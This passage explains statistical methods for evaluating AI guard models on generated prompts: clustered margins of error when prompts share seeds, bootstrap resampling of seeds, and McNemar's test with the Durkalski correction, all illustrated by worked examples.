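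Language model tests can have much stronger correlations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, about three times as large. If every passage had the same number of questions, that would imply a correlation of about 0.54 between scores on questions about the same passage. The same calculation gives about 0.28 for MGSM, which translates each of 250 mathematics questions into several languages. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore plausible for close rewordings of one request, though no study discussed here reports it for risky prompts.

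The correction changes the conclusion about model A. If each held-out score came from the 10,000 prompts above, ignoring the seeds would put the margin of error on its 4-point gain at about 1.3 points. The corrected margin is about 4.2 points, so the true gain could be zero. Model B's 14-point gain is well above that margin.

These margins treat the scores before and after training as if they came from different prompts. Both models labelled the same prompts, and accounting for this would usually narrow the margins. A laboratory can also estimate the uncertainty of retained gain directly by drawing 500 seeds at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ratio with all the prompts from each seed drawn. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give a range for the ratio. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions in the same way because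 paraphrases of one question are not independent. If the improvement on familiar prompts is close to zero, the range will be very wide, which shows that the ratio is unreliable.

### Comparing two guards on the same prompts

When two guards label the same prompts, the ones that both label correctly or both label wrongly say nothing about which guard is better. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which exactly one guard is right. If the first guard alone is right on *b* prompts and the second alone on *c*, the test calculates

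*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

Young used this test to compare guard models. If two guards were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing clinical AI, notes that researchers often prefer the test's mid-p variant when the sample is small or moderate.

The ordinary McNemar test assumes that the prompts are independent, but generated prompts often aren't. Suppose two guards label 1,000 prompts, 20 from each of 50 seeds. Guard B alone is right on 180 prompts and guard A alone on 80, so B leads by 10 percentage points. The test statistic is 100² ÷ 260, or 38.5, which looks conclusive.

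But those prompts may come from very few seeds. If guard B alone is right on every version of 9 seeds, guard A alone is right on every version of 4, and the two agree on all the others, then the comparison rests on 13 seeds.

*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* faced a similar problem when it compared patients' answers with those of their relatives, because each pair of people answered several questions. It used a correction from Durkalski and colleagues:

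*χ*² = (sum of *dₖ*)² ÷ (sum of *dₖ*²),

where *dₖ* is the difference between the two guards' shares of correct labels on seed *k*. In the example, the differences are 1 for nine seeds, −1 for four and 0 for the rest, so the result is 5² ÷ 13, or 1.9. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Miller's formula for paired and clustered data leads to the same conclusion, with a margin of about 14 points either way around B's 10-point lead. If the laboratory ignored the seeds, it would report a margin of 3 points.

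Pairing still helps when the seeds are numerous, because many of the same prompts are usually hard for both guards and a paired comparison removes that shared variation. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller. For guards that write out a verdict, which can vary between attempts, Miller advises using the model's probability of each verdict where possible and otherwise averaging several attempts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles both pairing and groups of related results.

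The same approach can compare one guard's results on public and new prompts if each new prompt has a public counterpart. The laboratory subtracts the guard's result on each public prompt from its result on the matching new prompt and groups the differences by seed. It can't do this with sets like Young's, whose new prompts aren't matched to particular public ones.
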